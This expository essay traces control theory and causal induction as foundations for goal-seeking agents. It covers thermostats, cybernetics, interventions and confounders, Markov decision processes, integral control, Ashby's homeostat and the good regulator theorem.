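# Control theory and causal induction as foundations for agents that learn to act toward goals

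## What does it mean for a machine to act toward a goal?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as someone wants, usually by measuring what it does and correcting it. Causal induction is the inference of causes from observation and experiment. The two developed in different fields, but a machine that learns to pursue a goal seems to need something from both. It needs a way to act on the difference between the current state and the desired one, and some knowledge of what its actions cause. The example of a heated room with a target temperature is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

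### The heated room

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, describes such a room over one morning. It is 50°F outside. The thermostat is set to 55°F until six o'clock, when the setting jumps to 65°F. The room is now too cold, so the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. When the temperature rises slightly above 65°F, the thermostat shuts off the furnace. The room then cools to slightly below 65°F and the cycle starts again.

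An *agent*, in the minimal sense, is a system that receives observations and issues actions. Here the agent is the thermostat, which receives a temperature and switches a furnace on or off. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on. Control engineers call the part they want to control the *plant*, which here includes both the furnace and the house. The *reference* is the value at which the controller must hold some variable, here 65°F. A *disturbance* is any other influence on that variable, such as heat leaking through the walls or an open door (lecture slides from the University of Illinois add the number of people in the house). The *state* is the set of facts sufficient to predict what happens next, given the action. For a room, that includes at least the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and probably whether the furnace is still hot. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based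 on observations. The thermostat's policy is roughly "on below 64°F, off above 66°F, otherwise leave the furnace as it is".

*Feedback* means using the measured result of past action to set the next action. The alternative is open-loop control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes as making a plan and executing it. An example is running a furnace for twenty minutes in every hour, regardless of the room's temperature. The Pearson chapter compares the two approaches in a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade reduces speed by 5 mph. With the throttle fixed at the right angle for 65 mph on the flat, the car climbs that hill at 60. If the controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the difference between the target speed and the measured speed, the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph, although the car also runs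 about 0.6 mph under the target on level road. The controller has no sensor for the hill and responds only to the speed error that the hill causes.

### The 1943 proposal

We naturally say that the thermostat heats the room *in order to* bring it to 65°F, but scientists long distrusted explanations of this kind. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains things by their ends, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Such explanations are troubling because an end lies in the future. If the warm room at seven o'clock explains why the furnace lit at six, a later event seems to produce an earlier one.

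In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow thought that scientists had rightly rejected the idea that later events cause earlier ones, but had thrown out the concept of purpose along with it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

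Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Not every machine qualifies. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A shooter can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify, because reaching the target is intrinsic to how it runs. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and even call the definition "operationally largely meaningless".

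"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that runs on negative feedback, meaning that the error, the difference between the object's present state and the goal state, controls what the object does next. Under this definition, the goal does not have to cause behaviour from the future. A target-seeking torpedo turns because of the current angle between its heading and its target, and everything that moves the rudder happens before the rudder moves. A teleological system in this sense can be fully deterministic.

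The two steps conflict somewhat. The paper holds that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet it also recognises purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike. The best reading is probably that a goal-directed movement needs a signal from the goal at some time, but only some movements also receive signals while under way.

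"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares a faulty machine with a patient who has damage to the cerebellum. A machine that chases a moving light and overcorrects each time it overshoots will swing in ever larger arcs and miss. When the patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in the same way until the water spills. The paper tentatively suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, but it argues only from this resemblance and reports no experiment to test the idea. The comparison mattered because it let a physiologist and an engineer describe a hand and a torpedo in the same terms and expect the same failures from both. Governors and thermostats were already old, but Pickering writes that the paper newly extended the analysis of servomechanisms to organisms and to intentional action in general. The anthropologist Margaret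 Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines (quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*). It is still disputed whether steering by error is enough to make something an agent rather than merely a mechanism.

### Seeing and doing

Rosenblueth and colleagues recommended studying purpose in a way that "avoids problems of causality". This approach works for a thermostat because its designer has already wired the output to something that heats the room. An agent that has to find its own means to a goal must consider what its actions cause.

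The Pearson chapter repeats an anecdote, perhaps too good to be true, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°". A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. This was flawless feedback control of the reading, since the worker had a reference, measured the error and acted to remove it. But cooling the thermometer did not cool the batch, because the reading is an effect of the batch's temperature and not a cause of it.

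We need a *causal graph* to state the mistake exactly. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) credits the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew such diagrams in the 1920s because an equation cannot show the direction of an effect. An equation for a symptom in terms of a disease can also be solved for the disease. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect of some unspecified size.

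Take a room whose heater $H$ someone switches by hand. The heater affects the temperature $T$, and the temperature affects the thermometer reading $R$, so the graph is $H \to T \to R$. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

$$P(h,t,r) = P(h)\,P(t \mid h)\,P(r \mid t)$$

An *intervention*, which Pearl writes $do(R = r)$, sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the formula, this means deleting that variable's own factor and leaving the others alone. If someone forces the reading to a value $r$, the factor $P(r \mid t)$ drops out, what remains is $P(h)\,P(t \mid h)$, and therefore

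$$P(t \mid do(r)) = P(t)$$

Suppose the room is warm half the time and the thermometer reads correctly nine times in ten. Someone who *sees* a high reading should be 90% confident that the room is warm. Someone who *makes* the reading high by holding a match to the thermometer learns nothing about the room and doesn't warm it, so the probability stays at 50%. Forcing the heater on does change the probability that the room is warm, because it deletes only $P(h)$ and leaves the link from heater to temperature intact.

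When a thermostat controls the heater, there is one more arrow, from the reading at one moment to the heater at the next. Forcing the reading up now makes the room colder. One of the textbook's authors discovered this at home after a renovation put new ovens against the wall behind the thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the heat raises the thermostat's reading, the heater stays off, and his study gets cold.

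Observing a variable can also help predict an outcome that setting the variable may not change, if the two share a cause. This common cause, called a *confounder*, makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts the storm, but turning it by hand brings no rain. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to show why an intervention must be defined carefully. If an experimenter checks the pressure before choosing where to set the needle, the needle and the storm may still correlate, even if she chooses freely. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may also see them improve through the placebo effect, because the act of treating them affects them independently of the drug. An intervention must therefore be "surgical", meaning that it can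 alter the outcome only through the variable in question.

A confounder can even reverse the ranking of two options. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic in which treatment A would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment B would cure fewer, say 30%. The physicians give A only to the oldest fifth of their patients, who don't recover on either treatment, and give B to everyone else. In the clinic's records, A has cured nobody and B has cured 37.5% of the patients who received it. An agent that learned from these records alone would pick the worse treatment, and more records of the same kind would make it more confident in that choice.

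### Decisions in sequence

A reference is a simple kind of goal. Most people who heat a room also care about fuel, and what they do this hour changes which choices they have in the next. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, a number scoring each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's task as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding such a policy from experience.

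Here is the room again, with made-up numbers. A warm hour earns 1 and an hour of burning fuel costs 0.5.

| Room now | Burner | Chance that the room is warm next hour | Reward this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | off | 0 | 0 |
| cold | on | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| warm | off | 0.6 | 1 |
| warm | on | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A thermostat turns the burner on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This policy keeps the room warm two-thirds of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5 an hour. Leaving the burner on all the time keeps the room warm 94% of the time but earns an average of only 0.44 an hour. The thermostat's policy is the best possible under these rewards.

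*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as the expected loss from following the learner's policy instead of the optimal one. In the notation of *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the usual definition over $T$ steps is

$$T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

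where $g^*$ is the best possible average reward per step and $R_t$ is the reward that the learner got at step $t$. In the room $g^*$ is 0.5. An agent that never turns the burner off has an expected regret of about 59 after a thousand hours, and the figure keeps climbing. An agent that starts the same way and changes to the better policy after a hundred hours stops at about 6. So regret includes the price of learning, and a learner does well if its regret grows ever more slowly.

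The third column of the table has to give the chance of a warm room if the agent *sets* the burner, and an agent that fills it in by watching somebody else may get it badly wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a shop whose manager decides each day whether to reorder, while an unrecorded factor, human error in stocking, affects both the decision and the day's profit. In the records, days with an empty store and no order bring a profit 10% of the time. If "no order" is imposed on an empty store from outside, the example's equations give a profit 82% of the time.

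### Three senses of "precursor"

Feedback control and causal induction are both older than learning machines, and people call them foundations or precursors of such machines. This can mean at least three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Calling control theory and causal induction foundations can be a claim about history. Cornelis Drebbel built a furnace that regulated its own temperature around 1620, James Watt's workshop fitted governors to steam engines from about 1788, and James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of governors in 1868. Coming earlier does not prove influence, but there is also testimony that work on control influenced reinforcement learning. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins, who devised the reinforcement learning method Q-learning, recalls finding Markov decision processes in a 1962 book by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.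 Their algorithms calculated the best policy from complete knowledge of the process. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside the process without knowing its structure, and came to see reinforcement learning as the same calculation done bit by bit, from experience. The historical case for causal induction is weaker. Bareinboim and colleagues write that causal inference and reinforcement learning evolved "with virtually no interaction between them".

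Calling control theory and causal induction foundations can also mean that learning systems contain parts that came from control theory or causal inference. Readers can check this by looking at the algorithms. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning as a direct approach to the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems, which means controlling a system as well as possible while still learning how it behaves. The December 2025 version of Murphy's overview of the field lists model predictive control and the linear quadratic regulator, two standard tools of control engineers, among its planning methods, but it has no chapter on causal inference.

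The most ambitious claim is that any learner good enough at reaching goals, across enough different situations, must have feedback or causal knowledge in some form, whether or not a designer put it there. An agent's design history and a list of its components can't establish this, because a builder might have borrowed a component that was merely convenient, and a network trained only on rewards might contain a causal model that nobody intended. Bareinboim and colleagues call causal knowledge "indispensable", but only for a class of tasks that they define in causal terms, so their claim is much narrower than one about any capable learner. Establishing the general claim requires a theorem whose assumptions real agents meet, and one highly capable agent without a causal model would refute it.

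## How does a feedback controller hold a goal without predicting anything?

A controller can hold a variable at a target while having almost no information about its environment, and some simple algebra shows how. Suppose that without heating a room would sit at $D$ degrees Celsius, and that the heater adds $O$ degrees. The room temperature is then

$$P = O + D$$

In the notation of *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013), $P$ is what the controller perceives, $O$ is its output, $D$ is the disturbance and $R$ is the reference. The formula leaves out the time a real room takes to warm up.

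### Proportional and integral control

A *proportional controller* sets its output to a fixed multiple of the error, $O = K(R - P)$. The multiple $K$ is the *gain*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$P = \frac{KR + D}{1 + K}$$

With $R = 20$ and $D = 5$, a gain of 9 brings the room to 18.5°C and a gain of 99 brings it to 19.85°C. If $D$ drops from 5 to 0, the room cools by half a degree with the lower gain and by a twentieth of a degree with the higher one, because the loop divides every disturbance by $1 + K$. Some error always remains, because the room needs 15 degrees of heating to reach 20°C and a proportional controller produces no output when the error is zero.

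An engineer could add a constant 15 to the output, but that amounts to a forecast of the weather, and it is wrong as soon as $D$ changes. *Integral control* avoids the forecast by letting the error set the output's rate of change:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P)$$

The output keeps rising while the room is too cold, keeps falling while it is too warm, and stops changing only when $P = R$. So if the loop settles at all, it settles at the reference, for any constant $D$. The error $e = R - P$ obeys $de/dt = -ke$, which means that it decays exponentially. With $k = 1$ per hour and the heater starting from zero, the error falls from 15 degrees to 5.5 after one hour, 0.75 after three and 0.1 after five. The output meanwhile approaches 15, which is exactly $R - D$, although the controller has no outdoor thermometer and $D$ appears nowhere in its rule. (Whether this accumulated number counts as a model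 of the disturbance is disputed.)

A ball in a bowl also returns to the centre after a push, but Kennaway points out that a constant push keeps it off-centre, while an integral controller uses a source of energy to cancel the push completely. Kennaway simulated this loop with $k = 100$ per second and a disturbance that wandered at random over about a second. The error varied about 23 times less than the disturbance. The output was almost a mirror image of the disturbance, which makes it hard to infer causes from such data.

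The error disappears only if the disturbance stays constant. If the outdoor contribution falls steadily by $a$ degrees an hour, the room stays $a/k$ degrees too cold. Raising $k$ reduces this error.

### What delay does to the loop

Hot water takes time to travel from a boiler to a radiator. If the heater's output reaches the room $\lambda$ hours late, then $P(t) = O(t - \lambda) + D$, and the error obeys

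$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t - \lambda)$$

The controller is now correcting an error that the room had $\lambda$ hours ago. Imagine that the error swings back and forth like a sine wave. The integrator's output lags the error by a quarter of a cycle. If the delay adds another quarter, the correction arrives when the error has already changed sign, and it pushes the room further off target. To find the gain at which such a swing just sustains itself, put $e = \cos \omega t$ into the equation. It works only if $\omega\lambda = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$ (or at still higher gains), so the loop is stable only for

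$$k < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda}$$

With a half-hour delay, the limit is about 3.14 per hour. Up to 0.74 per hour, the room returns to its target without overshooting. Between 0.74 and 3.14 it overshoots in swings that die away, and above 3.14 the swings grow. Kennaway gives the limit as "about $1/\lambda$", which leaves a sensible margin. Proportional control does worse in this simplified room, where a gain of 9 multiplies any deviation by nine every half hour. A real room heats up slowly, which lessens this effect but doesn't remove the limit.

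The cap on $k$ also limits how well the loop can correct for a changing disturbance. With the half-hour delay and a gain of 2 per hour, a room that loses a degree an hour to the weather stays half a degree too cold. A controller without a forecast can adjust only the gain, which cannot reduce this error below about a third of a degree.

### One causal fact that the designer supplies

Suppose someone connects the controller to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The controller still follows its rule exactly, but more output now makes the room colder, so $P = -O + D$ and the error obeys $de/dt = +ke$. With $k = 1$ per hour, an error of a tenth of a degree grows to about 15 degrees in five hours and keeps growing until the machine reaches full power.

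*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes an automatic pilot with its ailerons connected in reverse. After a small disturbance, it acts to increase the roll, and it persists "to the very end". So these controllers need the correct direction of effect, even though they can work without the size of the disturbance or an exact figure for the heater's power. That direction is a causal fact about what happens when the output changes, and the designer has built it into the sign of one term.

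Could a controller find the direction for itself? The control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured in 1983 that, for a certain class of simple adaptive controllers, none could work without being given the sign. Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, refuted this. The problem, as Fu and Barmish (1986) describe it in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, concerns a variable $x$ that the controller must bring to zero:

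$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + qu$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action. The number $a$ is positive, so $x$ runs away if left alone, and $q$ may have either sign. The designer knows neither number. One controller of Nussbaum's type uses

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = x^2, \qquad u = x\,z^2\cos z$$

The quantity $z$ adds up the squared error, so it never decreases. As $z$ grows, the multiplier $z^2 \cos z$ swings between positive and negative, more widely each time. While the multiplier has the wrong sign, $x$ grows, which makes $z$ grow faster until the sign changes. Once the multiplier has the right sign and is large enough, $x$ shrinks to zero, $z$ stops growing, and the multiplier stays constant.

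A short calculation shows that this always works. Dividing the rate of change of $x^2$ by that of $z$ and integrating from $z = 0$ gives

$$x^2 = x_0^2 + 2az + 2q\left(z^2\sin z + 2z\cos z - 2\sin z\right)$$

For large $z$, the term $z^2 \sin z$ outweighs the rest. Because it alternates in sign, it would eventually make the right-hand side negative whatever the sign of $q$. The left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so $z$ must stop growing before then, which can happen only if $x$ goes to zero. Starting from $x = 1$ with $a = 1$, the error first rises to about 2.3 if $q = 1$ or about 7.1 if $q = -1$, then decays to zero.

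The method is hard to use in practice. Fu and Barmish show that measurement noise keeps adding to $z$, so the multiplier may never settle. In their simulation, a ripple of 0.25 on the measurement destabilised a system that started at 5. A related controller that searches more exhaustively reached an error of 300,000 from a starting value of 1. Brogliato (1992) calls the early behaviour of schemes based on Nussbaum's idea "quite violent", because the controller can learn the direction only by acting, and the error grows while the direction is wrong.

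### Loops that set goals for other loops

A single loop controls one variable. William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, used many loops to explain behaviour. His *perceptual control theory*, set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), proposes that animals and people vary their actions to keep their perceptions at reference values. The loops form a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference of a lower one.

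In a car, cruise control can hold the speed while a second, higher loop holds the gap to the lorry in front at 40 metres. When the gap grows to 50 metres, the higher loop raises the speed reference from 90 to 92 km/h, and the cruise control adjusts the throttle. If the road then climbs, the cruise control opens the throttle further, and the gap hardly changes. The gap loop needs no information about hills, throttles or engines. It does need the cruise control to act fast, because the time the car takes to reach a new speed acts like a delay in the gap loop and limits its gain, just as slow pipes limit the gain of a heater.

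Spinal reflexes resist any displacement of a limb, which raises the old puzzle of how the brain can move a limb against them. Powers's hierarchy offers an answer. On this account, the brain changes the reference of the reflex and the reflex moves the limb, so the brain doesn't have to overcome it.

Researchers in this tradition look for controlled variables by pushing gently on something an animal or person might be controlling. If the subject's actions cancel the push, the variable is probably under control. They also build models of individual people. In one task, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target. Powers's model of this task is an integral controller with a short delay, in which the cursor moves at a speed proportional to its distance from the target a moment earlier. The model reproduces a person's movements to within about 4% of their range. Richard Marken gave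 six volunteers a harder task with two paddles and three lines, in which they had to keep two distances equal and hold both at 2 cm. A two-level model correlated with their behaviour at close to 0.99.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who does such a task well has to move the hand so that it cancels the disturbance almost exactly, so the movements of any two good performers will correlate highly, whatever mechanism each uses. A model that predicted the target's path might also come close to 0.99. Only the small remaining errors can distinguish the theories, and they provide less evidence. The tasks also test only the bottom of the hierarchy. Powers proposed eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and "system concepts", and models of the upper levels are still rudimentary. Mainstream psychology has not widely adopted the theory.

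The roboticist Rodney Brooks also wanted to do without internal simulation. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better to use "the world as its own model" than to maintain a central description of it. He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensing to action. In an early robot, the bottom layer steered away from whatever the sonar detected, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks got each layer working before he added the next. A higher layer could override a lower one, whereas Powers's higher loops act only through the lower ones.

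Brooks's group built another robot, Herbert, to collect empty drink cans from office desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between the fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had closed on something. The robot used no central record of having found a can to coordinate the two movements, so if a person put a can into the hand, the arm would draw back as if the robot had found the can itself.

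The main evidence for Brooks's position was that his robots moved about in ordinary offices, among people, when many others worked only in specially simplified rooms. He also argued from evolution, which took some three billion years to get from single cells to insects and only about 450 million more to reach humans. He concluded that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is fairly easy once they are in place. This argument is suggestive at best, since the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. Brooks left open how many layers such a robot could have before their interactions became unmanageable, and whether it could learn. A purely reactive robot also cannot select the right action when that action depends on something outside its sensors' range, such as a can it passed in another room.

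### The homeostat

Powers's loops and Brooks's layers work only if they are connected the right way round. In 1948 Ashby, a British psychiatrist, finished a machine he called the *homeostat*, which could find workable connections by itself.

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit puts out a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre. This current turns the magnets in all four units, including its own, so every magnet pushes on every other. The settings of each connection determine the strength and direction of the push. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after one is displaced, but with others, a small movement grows and the magnets move further and further from the centre.

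Each unit also has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the unit's connections a different setting. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings more than about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moves again. Once all the magnets are back within the limit, the switches stay where they are.

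Ashby uses the term *essential variables* for quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive. In the homeostat, the magnets' angles serve as the essential variables. The machine has two kinds of feedback. The currents continuously correct small displacements, and the switches change how the currents do this, but only after an angle passes its limit.

In the simplest demonstration, a single unit fed its output back to itself, and Ashby reversed the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, and the switch moved once, to a setting that happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable and then found settings that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again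 because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. Ashby claimed that a homeostat controlling the reversed ailerons would likewise make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until it levelled the aeroplane.

This is learning by trial and error in Ashby's strict sense. Trials begin only when something is wrong, each lasts for a limited time, and they stop at the first one that corrects the problem. The next trial is no better than the last, "but only different". The homeostat keeps no record of what failed or why. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to start over. It also fails where a single mistake is fatal, because its switches move only after a variable passes its limit.

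This method requires less design knowledge, but the search takes time. By Ashby's count, an engineer who wants to stabilise a linear system of a thousand variables has to set at least a thousand parameters correctly, while a homeostat of that size would need about six specifications. Suppose that a setting has a one in ten chance of working in any given environment, independently of the others, and that finding one for a single environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that works in three environments would then take an average of 100 seconds, and finding one that works in twenty would take about 320 billion years.

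Adding parts has the same effect. Ashby considers a thousand variables, each with a one in two chance of becoming stable in any second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is $2^{1000}$ seconds, or about $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries. If they search one at a time, and each stays stable while the next one searches, the average wait is about 33 minutes. If all thousand search separately at the same time, and each stays stable once it succeeds, it is about eleven seconds. (Ashby's own figures for the last two cases, eight minutes and half a second, are too low, but his conclusion still holds.) A faster machine would not help with the first case. The homeostat loses partial successes because when one part fails, the resulting changes can upset all the others.

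Ashby's remedy was to let many variables stay constant much of the time, so that the system splits into temporary groups that can adapt without disturbing each other. This helps only if the environment splits up in roughly the same way. For a practised driver, steering and changing gear become separate skills. But if all the parts of a problem affect each other, they can't be solved one at a time.

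Powers adopted the homeostat's idea, which he called *reorganization*, meaning random change to the control loops themselves when they fail to keep the body's essential variables in range. He later replaced the blind jumps with a method modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*, which Cziko describes in *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution* (2000). The bacterium swims straight ahead while it is getting closer to food and otherwise tumbles into a random new direction. It can't steer towards the food, but while the food is far away, about half of all random directions bring it closer, and it stays on those longer than on the others. Cziko illustrates the same idea, though not with an experiment, by describing a young driver on snow for the first time, who has to find a safe cornering speed by trying several. The method requires a signal that shows slight improvement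 or worsening, whereas the homeostat's relay is only open or closed.

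## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

The integral controller in the heated room ends up producing exactly the heat needed to make up for the weather, without an outdoor thermometer. Ashby came to think that any controller this successful must be a model of what it controls, and in 1970 he published a proof with the engineer Roger Conant. An earlier, simpler result of Ashby's concerns only how many different responses a controller needs.

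### Requisite variety

Suppose the weather alone would bring a room to 0, 5, 10 or 15°C with equal probability, and the heater can add either 5 or 10 degrees. Even with the best choice of setting each time, the room ends up at 10°C half the time and 20°C the other half. A heater with four settings (5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees) could reach 20°C every time.

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response then produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so a controller with $m$ responses can produce that outcome for at most $m$ disturbances. If there are $n$ disturbances, there must be at least $n/m$ different outcomes.

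The law also has a version for unequal probabilities, which uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a variable is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if one value is certain, one bit for a fair coin, and two bits for four equally likely values. Under the same assumption, anyone who knows the response $R$ and the outcome $Z$ can work out the disturbance $D$. It follows that

$$H(Z) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D) - H(R)$$

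In the example, the weather has two bits of entropy and the two-setting heater can remove at most one. The law requires a controller to have enough responses and, in practice, some way of matching them to the disturbances. It does not specify what the controller has to store or whether it needs a model.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that a regulator (their word for a controller) needs a model. In their proof, the system's state $S$ and the regulator's action $R$ together determine the outcome $Z$. At an airport, $S$ might include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, while $R$ covers what happens in the control tower. They take the probabilities of the states as given and define a regulator as any rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. They define success as making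 the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy is lowest when the outcome is constant, whatever its value, so a room that stays at 5°C all winter scores as well as one that stays at 20°C.

The proof is short. Suppose that in the same state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common overall. (Two outcomes at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, and at 60% and 40% it drops to 0.97.) A regulator that has reached the minimum therefore never does this. In any given state, all the actions it takes lead to the same outcome. It may still choose among them at random, but this achieves nothing, and Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Without the randomness, there is one action for each state:

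$$R = h(S)$$

This function $h$ is what they mean by a model. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

Two simple systems show how much or how little this can mean. In both, $S$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the regulator chooses $R$.

| State $S$ | Action $R$ | Outcome if $Z = S$ XOR $R$ | Outcome if $Z = S$ OR $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
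| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With XOR, the regulator must copy $S$ to keep the outcome at 0. Doing the opposite of $S$ would keep the outcome at 1, which also has zero entropy, so only a preference for 0 rules it out. A regulator that ignores $S$ leaves one bit of entropy. The theorem is informative in this case because anyone who sees an optimal regulator's actions can infer the state.

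When the outcome is the OR of $S$ and the regulator's action, a regulator that always chooses 1 gets the outcome 1 every time. A constant is still a function of $S$, so this regulator counts as a model, although its actions carry no information about the system. Another regulator chooses 1 when $S$ is 0 and tosses a coin when $S$ is 1. The outcome is still always 1, but the action is not a function of $S$, so by Conant and Ashby's definitions this is a good regulator that isn't a model. Their theorem covers only good regulators without needless randomness, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator.

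Another weakness, which Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that the proof gives the regulator $S$ itself as an input. A regulator that just passes its input through would then count as a "model" of an arbitrarily complicated system. Wentworth shows that the proof still works if the regulator instead receives data from which $S$ can be worked out. An optimal regulator without needless randomness then behaves as if it reconstructed $S$ and chose an action based on it. But it doesn't have to reconstruct anything internally, since a fixed table from sensor readings to actions would behave the same way. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem "correct but trivial", which seems fair for the theorem, though not for the question it was meant to answer.

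If the data leave the state uncertain, the best action depends on the *posterior*, the probability of each possible state given the data. Wentworth proved this for a regulator that maximises expected utility (the average value of its outcomes) but left open the case of a regulator that minimises entropy. That case is harder because the regulator's best action for one reading can depend on its actions for other readings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for an entropy-minimising regulator with imperfect knowledge.

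### Storing information before the task arrives

Wentworth's repair changes the regulator's problem to require memory. The regulator first receives data $X$ about the system and stores a summary $M$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines its task, and it must choose its action using only $M$ and $Y$.

A caretaker reads a weather report each evening and decides the next morning whether to preheat a hall. Preheating is worth 1 if the day turns out cold and nothing otherwise, and the fuel costs $c$. The best rule is to preheat whenever the probability of a cold day is above $c$. If $c$ is always 0.5, the caretaker needs to remember only one bit overnight, whether the probability was above 0.5. But if $c$ can be anything between 0 and 1 and the caretaker learns it only in the morning, one bit is not enough. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, require different decisions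 if $c$ is 0.65, and any two different probabilities have some possible cost between them. The caretaker therefore has to remember the probability itself, but doesn't need to remember anything else about the report.

Wentworth's general proof follows the same steps. It has four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- The information arrives in at least two stages.
- The regulator stores as little as it can while staying optimal.
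- For any two different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best action under each.

Two data sets must then lead to the same stored summary if and only if they lead to the same posterior. The summary $M$ therefore encodes the posterior on $S$ and nothing else.

This is a much better theorem than the original, because it concerns what the regulator stores internally. But it requires both optimality and economy to be exact. A caretaker with plenty of paper could just keep the report. A trained neural network roughly fits the theorem's setup, since its weights have to store what it will need before the next input arrives, but nothing forces them to store only the minimum. $M$ also describes only the state of the system. How the system responds to actions must be built into the rule that turns $M$ and $Y$ into an action, and the theorem doesn't specify in what form. Later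 theorems about agents with many goals also use the idea that an agent facing a variety of tasks needs a model.

### A copy of the disturbance

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham identified a different sense in which a controller needs a model, with their *internal model principle*. It explains why an integral controller cancels a constant disturbance completely but falls behind a drifting one.

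Francis and Wonham describe disturbances and references as the output of an *exosystem*, an imaginary system the controller cannot influence. The feedback loop must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics if the error is to vanish in the long run for every signal the exosystem can produce, even when the plant differs slightly from the designer's figures.

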